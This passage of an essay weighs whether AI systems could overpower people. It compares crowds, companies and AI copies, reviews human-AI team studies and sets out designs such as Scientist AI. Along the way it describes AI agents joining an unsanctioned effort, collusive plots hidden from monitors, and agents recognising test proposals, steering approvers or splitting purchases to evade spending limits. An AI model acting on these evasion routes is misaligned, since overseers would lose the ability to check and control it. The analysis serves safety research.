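A larger crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Michigan Public (2025) reported that about 143,000 people held him to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks. The World again voted on each move, and each side had 24 hours per move. According to LatestLY (2025), Chess.com, which hosted the game, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The game used freestyle rules, in which the back-row pieces are shuffled at the start, so memorised openings were less useful.

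*Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports a total of 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so most of the people who signed up did not vote on a typical move. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of voters chose a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it lost to another move by only 700 votes. The World had five coaches, including a grandmaster, and its members gradually got better at spotting dangerous moves in advance. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) describes the play of the team and its advisers as solid and accurate.

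TarjeiJS does not mention chess engines, but some voters may have used one. Engines that run on an ordinary phone now play much better than Carlsen, and nobody could watch 143,000 people at home. The draw is therefore uncertain evidence of what people can do without engines.

Even if nobody in the crowd used an engine, the draw would not show that the crowd was much better than its best members. By the Elo formula, an amateur rated 1,300 points below Carlsen would average less than 0.001 points per game against him, so the crowd certainly played far above the level of an ordinary member. But a grandmaster rated 230 points below him would average about 0.21, mostly from draws, so one draw is not surprising for a team with a grandmaster advising it.

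Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, mentions three earlier games of this kind. Together with Kasparov's game, Carlsen's in 2025 and one that Anatoly Karpov played in 1996, they give the crowds a modest record:

| Year | Champion or future champion | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
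| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Online voters in a Norwegian newspaper's match | Draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 people | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | About 143,000 people | Draw |

The crowds won none of these games. At a task that is hard to divide, tens of thousands of people may do little better than the best few among them. An AI that is much better than the best human at such a task could probably beat a very large group of people.

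### Why companies haven't taken over

Companies organise people more effectively than an online vote does. Grace uses them to test the case for AI risk by replacing "AI" with "corporation" at each step. Companies pursue goals, and it is hard to give them exactly the goals that society would want. A company that seeks only revenue might be useful for a while, then become powerful enough to cause serious harm. Companies can also do far more than any individual, so by the argument's logic they should gradually gain control of the future. People worry about corporate power but don't usually expect it to end humanity. Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much about corporations".

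One reply is that companies consist of people. Directors can go to prison for what their company does, employees can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and all of them need food and clean air. A company might knowingly sell a harmful product, as tobacco companies have, but its directors are unlikely to approve a plan that would kill them. Managers also have their own careers and families, so a company rarely puts all its effort into a single goal.

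A company can seize power even when its members are human. The English East India Company began as a trading business, had an army of roughly 200,000 by the early nineteenth century, and came to rule much of India. But it depended on a state that could overrule it, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Today's companies also face rivals, courts and tax authorities, whose staff think as fast as the companies' own staff.

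Another reply starts from this equality of speed. However many people a company hires, they will never write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. AI systems might be able to, and people could then have much less time to respond to a hostile AI than to a hostile company.

Critics of the comparison also argue that a company can't become a superintelligence just by adding people. An aircraft manufacturer can design a much better aeroplane than any of its engineers could alone, because the work can be divided. But if the company had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player. Business strategy may be more like Go than aircraft design, since companies often make choices that a clever employee can see are mistaken.

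Grace anticipates such replies. If companies are safe because they consist of humans, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough, the argument about AI has to include those facts. Her objection succeeds against the simple claim that anything more capable than an individual human will take control. It is much weaker against an argument about systems that think faster than people, have no human members and can outdo the best human at tasks that can't be divided. But that argument needs separate evidence that AI systems will have these features and will act together.

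### Groups made of copies

A person needs about twenty years to become an engineer, and most of her skills die with her. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. A copy doesn't automatically know what the others have discovered, but the copies can exchange notes faster than people can read them, and developers can use their work to train the next version. AI systems can therefore have all the advantages of human groups in some form. Grace herself expects superhuman AI to be better than people at coordinating.

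Copies of an AI model working in parallel can solve problems that a single attempt would miss. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) gave a model a set of real software faults to repair. It solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt succeeded for 56 per cent of the faults. A stronger model of the time had solved 43 per cent with single attempts.

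After 250 attempts at each fault, the model still hadn't solved 44 per cent of them. If its chance had been 15.9 per cent on each attempt at every fault, it would have solved practically all of them. It must have had almost no chance with many of the faults, so they were effectively its level-10 problems. Today's models can repair far more faults, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever they still can't do.

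Searching is also less useful when nobody can tell which answer is right. Software tests can pick out a working repair from 250 attempts. On mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues tried methods such as choosing the most common answer. These methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though correct answers continued to turn up. Kasparov's opponents also had difficulty telling which option was right on move 54.

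Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more often. In the formula for averaging guesses, ρ would be high, so a thousand copies might be hardly more reliable than ten. Human groups have an advantage here because their members have had different lives and educations.

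### How well AI agents work together

AI agents already work in teams, usually with a lead agent that divides up a task and combines the results. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that such a team did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research questions. But the team processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. In early versions, the system sometimes created 50 assistants for a simple question, or agents distracted one another with constant updates.

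Teams can also do worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The agents in a team put effort into communicating, which left less for the problem itself.

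Teams of AI agents fail in many of the same ways as teams of office workers. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in records of AI teams at work. Agents ignored what other agents had told them, didn't ask when instructions were unclear, stopped before the job was finished, or approved work without checking it properly.

Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, and results from 2025 may already understate what AI teams can do. Some limits will remain, because steps that depend on earlier ones can't run in parallel, however well the AI systems communicate. But human groups face the same limits and communicate much more slowly. Coordination problems may delay when groups of AI systems outperform human organisations, but they are not a reason to think this will never happen.

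### Whether AI systems would act together against people

We cannot predict what AI systems will cooperate on just from knowing that they can cooperate. Grace argues that the danger depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals. All AI systems together probably couldn't take over the world if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million of today's civilisations. She also thinks most AI work might go to the tasks people assign.

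Even a small share of AI effort could amount to a lot of work. Suppose that AI systems do half of the world's thinking, that AI agents do a fifth of that half, and that 1 per cent of the agents' effort goes to unauthorised goals. Those goals would receive 0.1 per cent of all thinking. But if the human half is the work of 3.5 billion people, 0.1 per cent of the total equals the work of 7 million people, or 70 times the staff of the Manhattan Project.

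This effort would be dangerous only if it were directed at a common aim. Seven million workers with different aims would mostly get in one another's way. Copies of the same model might have similar goals and predict one another easily, which would help them cooperate. But they might also have conflicting instructions from different owners, or each pursue only its own task. AI agents have already cooperated without permission. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned effort.

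A group working against its owners also has to avoid discovery. Human coups often fail because the plotters can't be sure whom to trust, and every new recruit may inform on the others. If each of 1,000 participants has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one does is again about 63 per cent. This calculation assumes that the participants behave independently, which copies of one model may not. If one copy would keep the secret, the others probably would too. Developers might therefore be more likely to discover such a plan if they used several different models to monitor one another, provided the monitors didn't join in.

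## People using AI tools compared with AI acting alone

People facing hostile AI agents would have AI of their own. Grace points out that human ability grows as tools improve, because it includes whatever people can do with the latest ones. An AI agent making art in late 2022 would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator. To take control, an autonomous AI would have to beat people using the best tools available, which is harder than beating people without them.

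Grace argues that people using AI tools may perform only slightly worse than AI agents. If so, people would lose power more slowly, and governments could offset the gap by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage.

### What an agent gains over a person with tools

Grace sees three possible advantages for an agent over a person whose tools have the same abilities. One is that no equivalent tool may exist. Perhaps any training that produces a certain ability also turns the system into an agent, so people could get the ability only by running the agent. That would give agents a decisive advantage in any field where it was true. So far it hasn't been a serious problem, because companies usually build an agent by taking a model that answers questions and letting it choose its own next steps. People can then use the same abilities as a tool or as an agent.

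An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step, while a tool is given only its own part of the job. Suppose a firm is in a dispute with a supplier it will need again next year. If a manager asks a tool for the strongest possible letter, it may write one that wins the argument but ends the relationship, unless she thinks to mention next year. The agent's advantage matters most when the parts of a task affect one another in ways that are hard to write down, and little when someone can specify each part exactly, as with a bolt that has to carry a certain load.

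People use their own mental abilities more smoothly than tools. Grace compares someone who can multiply quickly in his head with someone who has to get out a calculator. The first person may buy cheaper groceries because he compares prices more often, but he won't make better large financial decisions, since anyone will get out a calculator for those. She therefore expects AI agents to have a large advantage in rapid conversation and fast-changing strategic situations, while people with AI tools might still do most one-off, important work such as advanced science.

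The trouble with this last prediction is that a large task can contain thousands of small ones. If a researcher needs 30 seconds to put a question to a tool and read the answer, 10,000 questions take about 83 hours, or two working weeks. She can save that time by handing over larger pieces of work. The system then makes the small decisions itself, so it has become an agent, at least for that piece of work. In 2026, many people already set a task for an AI agent, let it write and test software for hours, and then look at the result. In practice, the comparison is therefore often between supervised and unsupervised agents.

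### Whether people could match a long-term planner

Barak and Edelman made the most detailed case that people with AI tools could compete with AI acting alone. Their 2022 essay divides work by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, and programmers can run software to test it, but nobody can confidently assess a ten-year company strategy until the company has carried it out. "Short-term AI" does work that people can judge quickly. It includes systems that act on their own, such as those that drive cars or trade shares, as well as tools. "Long-term AI" plans and acts over years.

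They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. They argue that an AI with long-term goals could take control only if AIs of that kind were much more powerful than AIs with short-term goals in several key fields. Otherwise people could get nearly the same power from the short-term systems, and a hostile AI would face a much stronger humanity than today's.

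One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is that long-range prediction is difficult, which limits how much a planner gains from being cleverer. They cite forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions on which nobody can beat random guessing. Effort improves forecasts on the questions in between, and they expect AI's advantage to lie there too.

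They also think long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step plan avoids every dead end about 37 per cent of the time. A 1,000-step plan does so only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a system in training would hardly ever see one succeed. In a game, the system can return to an earlier position and try something else, but it can't undo a company's bankruptcy.

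Even if someone built a powerful AI with long-term goals, people might be able to extract its useful parts and run them without those goals. People might also be able to check ideas they could never have come up with themselves. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took humanity thousands of years to discover.

Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could follow the reasoning and later check whether market share had grown. An AI chief executive would choose a strategy that had no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of millions of variations that no person could read. The directors would have to trust the AI blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would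 do this and see little evidence that such elaborate strategies work in an unpredictable world.

One commenter on the essay objected that scientists and engineers also need long-term plans. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but nobody knew whether it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, are thinking about the next quarter. Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough.

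Critics have also questioned the comparison with weather. Weather forecasts made far enough ahead are no better than the seasonal average, but money and technology can accumulate for decades. An AI that steadily gained both wouldn't need to predict any particular event. Defenders reply that the predictable part of the future is usually simple, so people with good tools can predict it too. That may be true of the plan "earn money and invest it", but carrying it out involves thousands of decisions that an AI could make slightly better than people.

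Another difficulty is that people have to tell short-term AI what to do. Someone defending a computer network needs to define what counts as an attack, and a proof that the software is secure doesn't cover a fault in the hardware. Defenders of the essay answer that security experts already catalogue and score weaknesses in software, so people could train tools to find them before attackers do. This answer works well for software but less well for defences against engineered diseases, because nobody can safely test whether those defences are complete.

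In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, had achieved very little success outside games and other simple settings. Companies have since used it to make language models much better at mathematics and programming, and the resulting agents can complete tasks with many steps. Most of these tasks are still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, since someone can check the result within hours or days. Nobody has run the several-year contest between two firms that they describe, so their central claim remains untested. But the tasks that AI can do alone have been getting longer, and their argument holds only if that growth slows before AI can handle company strategy on its own.

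### Experiments with human-AI teams

Many researchers have tested whether a person with AI does better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

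The human-AI teams did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But on average the teams performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, with a g of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study that used the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants for different tasks:

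| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people know when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

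If the person and the AI in the hotel task made mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 48 per cent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69 per cent of those disagreements. To be more accurate than the AI alone, the person would have to choose correctly in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements, even though she is only slightly better than chance at judging reviews herself.

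The type of work also seemed to matter. Teams lost performance when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) but may have gained when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The teams again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those the teams still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

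An unusual weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems were probably out of date. Results varied enormously between experiments, and an average over such different tasks can't predict how a particular hospital or bank would fare. Both analyses also picked the better performer after seeing the scores, which slightly inflates the standard that teams have to meet.

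In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Half could use the AI model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and they had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, yet access to it barely improved doctors' scores. Written cases favour AI, however, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts.

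Teams may do better if people and AI divide the work instead of both doing all of it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. This is only a correlation, and researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that suited it. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

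These experiments suggest that people often choose badly between their own judgement and the AI's, but they don't suggest that people who own good AI must lose to an AI without owners. People can divide the work and leave some tasks to AI alone. A company can let AI filter hotel reviews, use experts with AI to classify birds, and keep its directors in charge of both.

### Chess with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that came to outplay them. In June 1998 Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both could consult a chess engine during play. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines, so the engines seem to have cancelled much of his advantage.

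Two amateurs won a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. They beat teams that included grandmasters because they were very good at working with chess software. Results like these led many people to expect that a person using chess software would keep outperforming the software alone.

Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a tournament that included such teams, and the best team came third. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament of this kind since the release of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught system, presumably because the human partner would add nothing. The 2017 result alone proves little, but nobody has since produced strong evidence that human-engine teams play better than engines alone.

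Correspondence chess gives people more favourable conditions. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. CCLA, an American league for correspondence players, has published the results of the world championship finals:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
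| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The last figure would be higher still if one player hadn't lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner.

In the next final, the only wins came from forfeits. In the online discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Jouni (2023) counted 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Another participant guessed that the only win might come from somebody copying the engine's move incorrectly. Then one of the finalists, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died. According to the biography *Aleksandr Dronov*, he had drawn six games and forfeited the other ten, and every other game in the final ended in a draw. The ten opponents who won by forfeit became joint world champions.

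Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He had only two more wins than losses in the final, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In earlier years he could find moves that engines missed. In one game, a published book and the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw, because the opponent could block all progress. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

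In the 32nd final, Edwards tried to exploit the same weakness with a slow plan in four stages. His opponent took 37 moves to make one of the pawn advances Edwards wanted. Edwards thought he could force the next one, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew anyway. He now thinks slow manoeuvring like this may be the main hope left for human players.

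His experience partly supports Barak and Edelman, since humans kept their advantage longest in planning far ahead. But it also shows that such an advantage can shrink quickly. Edwards dates the change to the two years when neural network engines replaced older ones.

Edwards (2023) doesn't accept that the human partner has become useless in correspondence chess. In a magazine article, he dismissed the idea that anyone could draw with the experts by running an engine on a laptop, and challenged people who believe it to prove it. He says the experts spend a huge amount of time learning to work with their engines. The draws between finalists don't show whether he is right, because every finalist was an expert with an engine. A better test would enter several engines without human partners and see whether they lost.

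The drawn chess games are mildly encouraging for people facing a hostile AI. A player with equally good tools and plenty of time rarely loses, even if the tools do most of the analysis. But chess between near-perfect players tends to end in a draw, so small differences in skill rarely affect the result. In business or war, those differences may add up. The players also had days for each move, while people defending a computer network may have only minutes to respond.

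### The cost of keeping a person involved

When a person and an AI work together, the person's share of the work limits how fast they can finish, however fast the AI becomes. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, and a person still has to spend 10 of them setting the task, checking the work and making decisions. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.8 hours. The whole job then takes 11.8 hours, which is about 8.5 times faster than before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the job would still take 10 hours, so it could be at most 10 times faster.

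The formula is the same as for the medical project that had to wait for cells to grow, with the person's time in place of the waiting. The speed-up depends on how much of the original time people still need:

| Share of original time people need | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
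| 1% | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 48 | 500 | 1,000 |

An AI that needed no human time would finish the 100-hour job in two hours, almost six times as fast as the team. The person's share of the team's time grows as the AI gets faster, from 85 per cent when the AI works at 50 times human speed to 99 per cent at 1,000 times.

Checking is the hardest part to shorten, because the amount to check grows with the AI's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the title of a 2026 paper by He and colleagues, describes the problem. For example, an editor who can properly check five reports in an eight-hour day has 96 minutes for each. If AI writes 250 reports a day, she can either let 245 wait or spend less than two minutes on each.

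She could also check five reports at random and approve the rest unread. If 10 per cent of the 250 reports have a serious fault, she has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one report does, her chance of finding it is 2 per cent. Random checks are therefore reasonable for detecting common mistakes, but they would probably miss an AI that misbehaves only once, at an important moment.

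Tools can make checking faster. Software tests find many faults without anyone reading the code, and a mathematician can use a computer to verify every step of a proof. This supports Barak and Edelman's point that it is often easier to check a solution than to find one. Tools help less with a marketing strategy or a policy recommendation, because no such test exists for them. Another AI could review those, but the person would still have to decide whether to trust the reviewing AI.

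### When the AI has tools too

One reply to Grace and to Barak and Edelman is that an AI agent could use all the tools people use. If a person with AI tools does better than a person alone, an AI with the same tools may do better still. Barak and Edelman accept that a long-term AI might have short-term AI working for it. Both sides would then have the same tools, and the outcome would depend on whether the human or the AI directed them better.

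The reply is probably right about many individual tasks. The experiments suggest that people usually made the result worse when the AI was already better than they were, and the speed calculation adds a further disadvantage. But even a consistent advantage for the AI might be small. If the human director chooses almost as well and has the same engineers, the AI gains only as much as its choices are better. An AI that starts with few resources would need a larger advantage to overtake people who start with nearly all of them.

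How much speed matters depends on what else takes time. If the 100-hour job is part of a project that also involves 1,000 hours of waiting for deliveries and permits, the team finishes in about 1,012 hours and the AI alone in 1,002. Involving a person makes the project about 1 per cent longer. If the job is to stop an intruder who needs three hours to copy a company's files, the AI alone succeeds and the team finishes nine hours too late. Keeping people involved is therefore much less of a disadvantage in slow decisions, such as where to build a factory, than in fast ones.

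People could respond by using their own autonomous agents for the fast work, and many companies already let software block suspicious network traffic without human approval. This removes the speed disadvantage, but it helps only if those agents do what their owners want. People who delegate all their fast decisions would be relying on one group of AI agents to protect them from another, rather than working as a human team with tools.

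### Improving the result and keeping control

A person can be included in a process to improve the result or to keep control of it. The experiments measured only the result. Participants who judged hotel reviews did worse than the AI would have done alone, but they still decided which reviews to accept. If the AI had started to approve every review from one hotel chain, some participants might have noticed. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that helping people do better than they would alone can be a sensible aim when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when an AI doesn't share human values. In those cases, losing four percentage points of accuracy may be acceptable to keep someone in place who can refuse the AI's recommendations.

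A person can also improve an AI's work without having any control over the AI. A worker who corrects the spelling in an AI's letters makes them better but has no say in who receives them.

A person who approves an AI's work in name only may neither improve it nor control it. For example, an editor who spends two minutes on each AI-written report is unlikely to improve it, and if she approves all of them, the AI effectively decides what goes out. To have real control, she would need enough time to understand what she is approving, some information that doesn't come from the AI, and the authority to refuse. Refusing also must not have consequences so serious that nobody would ever do it.

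Barak and Edelman's AI adviser meets some of these conditions, because the directors can check whether market share rises as promised. But the adviser could still influence the decision by choosing which options to show them. If it presents three plans that all suit its own purposes, it hardly matters which one the directors pick. A director who signs each of the AI chief executive's decisions has even less control, because each step makes sense only as part of a plan he can't follow. Critics add that an autonomous AI running a company could recruit a person to act as the company's public head, so that its records would show a human in charge. They say plenty of people would accept the role for the money and status.

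An organisation can test whether its approvers review proposals properly by giving them some with deliberate faults. An approver who rejects 45 out of 50 faulty proposals is a real check, unlike one who rejects only two. But the test covers only the kinds of fault its designers thought of, and a capable AI might recognise the test proposals and treat them differently.

People can also keep some control by setting limits in advance instead of approving each step. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, so nobody has to approve millions of separate trades. Similarly, a company could let an AI agent spend up to a fixed amount and require a person's decision for anything larger. The person would spend much less time on approvals, and the team could work much faster. The limit would have to apply to the agent's total spending,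 because otherwise the agent could split a large purchase into many small ones. The agent must also be unable to change the program that enforces the limit.

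## Building powerful AI that has no goals of its own

A spending limit restrains an agent only as long as the agent can't find a way around it. An AI with no goals of its own would have no reason to look for one. If such a system could be as capable as an agent, people could use superintelligence without creating a rival. The dominance argument assumes that the AI acts on goals that conflict with human ones, and that premise would then be false.

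### Oracles, tools and services

One old proposal is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle can't send money or start a machine, but people act on its answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue them by influencing its users. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle, such as isolating its computer from the outside world. Such precautions are necessary only if the oracle may already have goals.

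Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). In his account, both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely results and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps. He thought even a very general AI might work this way, and he criticised the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting the possibility.

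Displaying the result works well for routes, because a driver can understand a route at a glance. A plan to reorganise a country's hospitals might have thousands of consequences, and the tool can't display them all. If its summary leaves out one that people would hate, they may approve the plan. A tool can therefore cause serious harm without having a goal, because nobody can check everything it recommends.

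In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that developers don't need to put every ability into one system. He described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job with limited resources and time. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous, and a third to plan trials. Other services would help develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system redesigning itself. Together, the services could do what people expect of a superintelligent agent, but none would have aims beyond its current job.

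AI companies have not followed this plan closely. They mostly train large general models and use the same model for translation, programming and legal research. Drexler's limits can still apply to each job, since a company can give a general model one task, a fixed budget and no memory of earlier tasks. But the limits restrict the model less as the jobs get longer. For example, a service that runs a drug programme for ten years would have to plan like an agent.

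Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that people can manage systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous and skilled, but it can only drive. Under his proposal, companies could still build powerful tools. His measures include a cap of 10²⁷ calculations on the training of any model, and strict legal liability for developers whose systems come close to combining all three properties.

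One difficulty is that developers can easily turn a general tool into an agent. A cap on the computing used to train a model helps, because it applies regardless of what people later do with the model. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and governments would have to keep lowering the cap. The cap would also have to apply in every country that can train large models.

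### What Scientist AI removes

Karnofsky, Drexler and Aguirre would restrict how people use or combine AI's abilities. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, instead wants to change how the AI learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, because it would try to understand the world rather than change it.

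One analysis divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has practically no affordances, because she can't move. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the evidence favours neither. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no such preference if it is trained only on the probability it assigned to the right answers. It would acquire one if its developers penalised mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

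Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI must have intelligence, goals, and ways to act on the world to pose a danger of escaping human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals and very few ways to act, since it could only give probabilities. They would both remove its goals and limit its ways to act so that one safeguard remains if the other fails.

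### From explanations to probabilities

Scientist AI has two main components. The first, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

This is Bayes' rule with a preference for short theories. Suppose fish are dying in a lake. One theory is that hot weather is killing them, and a second is that hot weather and a chemical leak are both killing them. If the second theory takes three more bits to state, it starts with an eighth of the first's weight. If it also makes the observed pattern of deaths four times as probable as the first does, it ends up with half the first's weight. If these are the only two theories, the first has a probability of two thirds and the second one third.

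The other component, the inference machine, turns the weighted theories into probabilities for answers. Someone might ask whether fish will die next summer if the weather is cool. If the chance is 3 per cent on the first theory and 60 per cent on the second, the answer is

(2/3 × 3%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 22%.

In practice there are far too many theories to add up like this, so a neural network learns to approximate the average. The world model can help train this network by generating synthetic examples. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on as many games as the rules can generate.

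The designers keep several theories because an ordinary neural network may settle on just one. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to split probability between two explanations that fit the data about equally well. A network that settled on the hot-weather explanation would estimate the risk at 3 per cent, and the council might decide not to look for a leak.

Averaging can account only for theories that the system has found. If the world model never generates a theory that includes a leak, the answer is still 3 per cent, and it looks just as trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it at least considers the explanations people have already thought of.

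### How the designers hope to prevent goals

A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and is then rewarded for replies that people like. Bengio thinks both stages can give the model aims that nobody intended, such as pleasing its users or avoiding shutdown.

To avoid the first problem, Scientist AI would learn from labelled records. If someone claims in a forum post that a certain herb cures flu, the record would list who made the claim and when. The system would have to assign a probability to the separate statement that the herb cures flu. It can then treat what people write, such as a plea not to be switched off, as evidence about the author, and explain why they wrote it without learning to write such things itself.

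To avoid the second, the designers would never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit those data and its prior assumptions. If a forecast causes a panic, the panic can't affect the system's score in that round of training. Developers may add the panic to a later system's data, as one more event to explain.

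Scientist AI also has no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. In principle, each question has a single correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer based on the effects it would have. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. Calculating a conditional probability involves dividing by the probability of the assumption. If that probability is zero, the result is undefined, and any answer would be consistent with the math. Bengio and colleagues want the system to refuse such questions, and perhaps also those that assume something extremely improbable.

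The last safeguard is the preference for short theories. A theory with a hidden agenda has to include the agenda, which makes it longer, and 10 extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. This is a good reason to expect few hidden agendas among the theories, but a weaker reason to trust the neural network that approximates them, because the network could acquire goals that appear in no theory.

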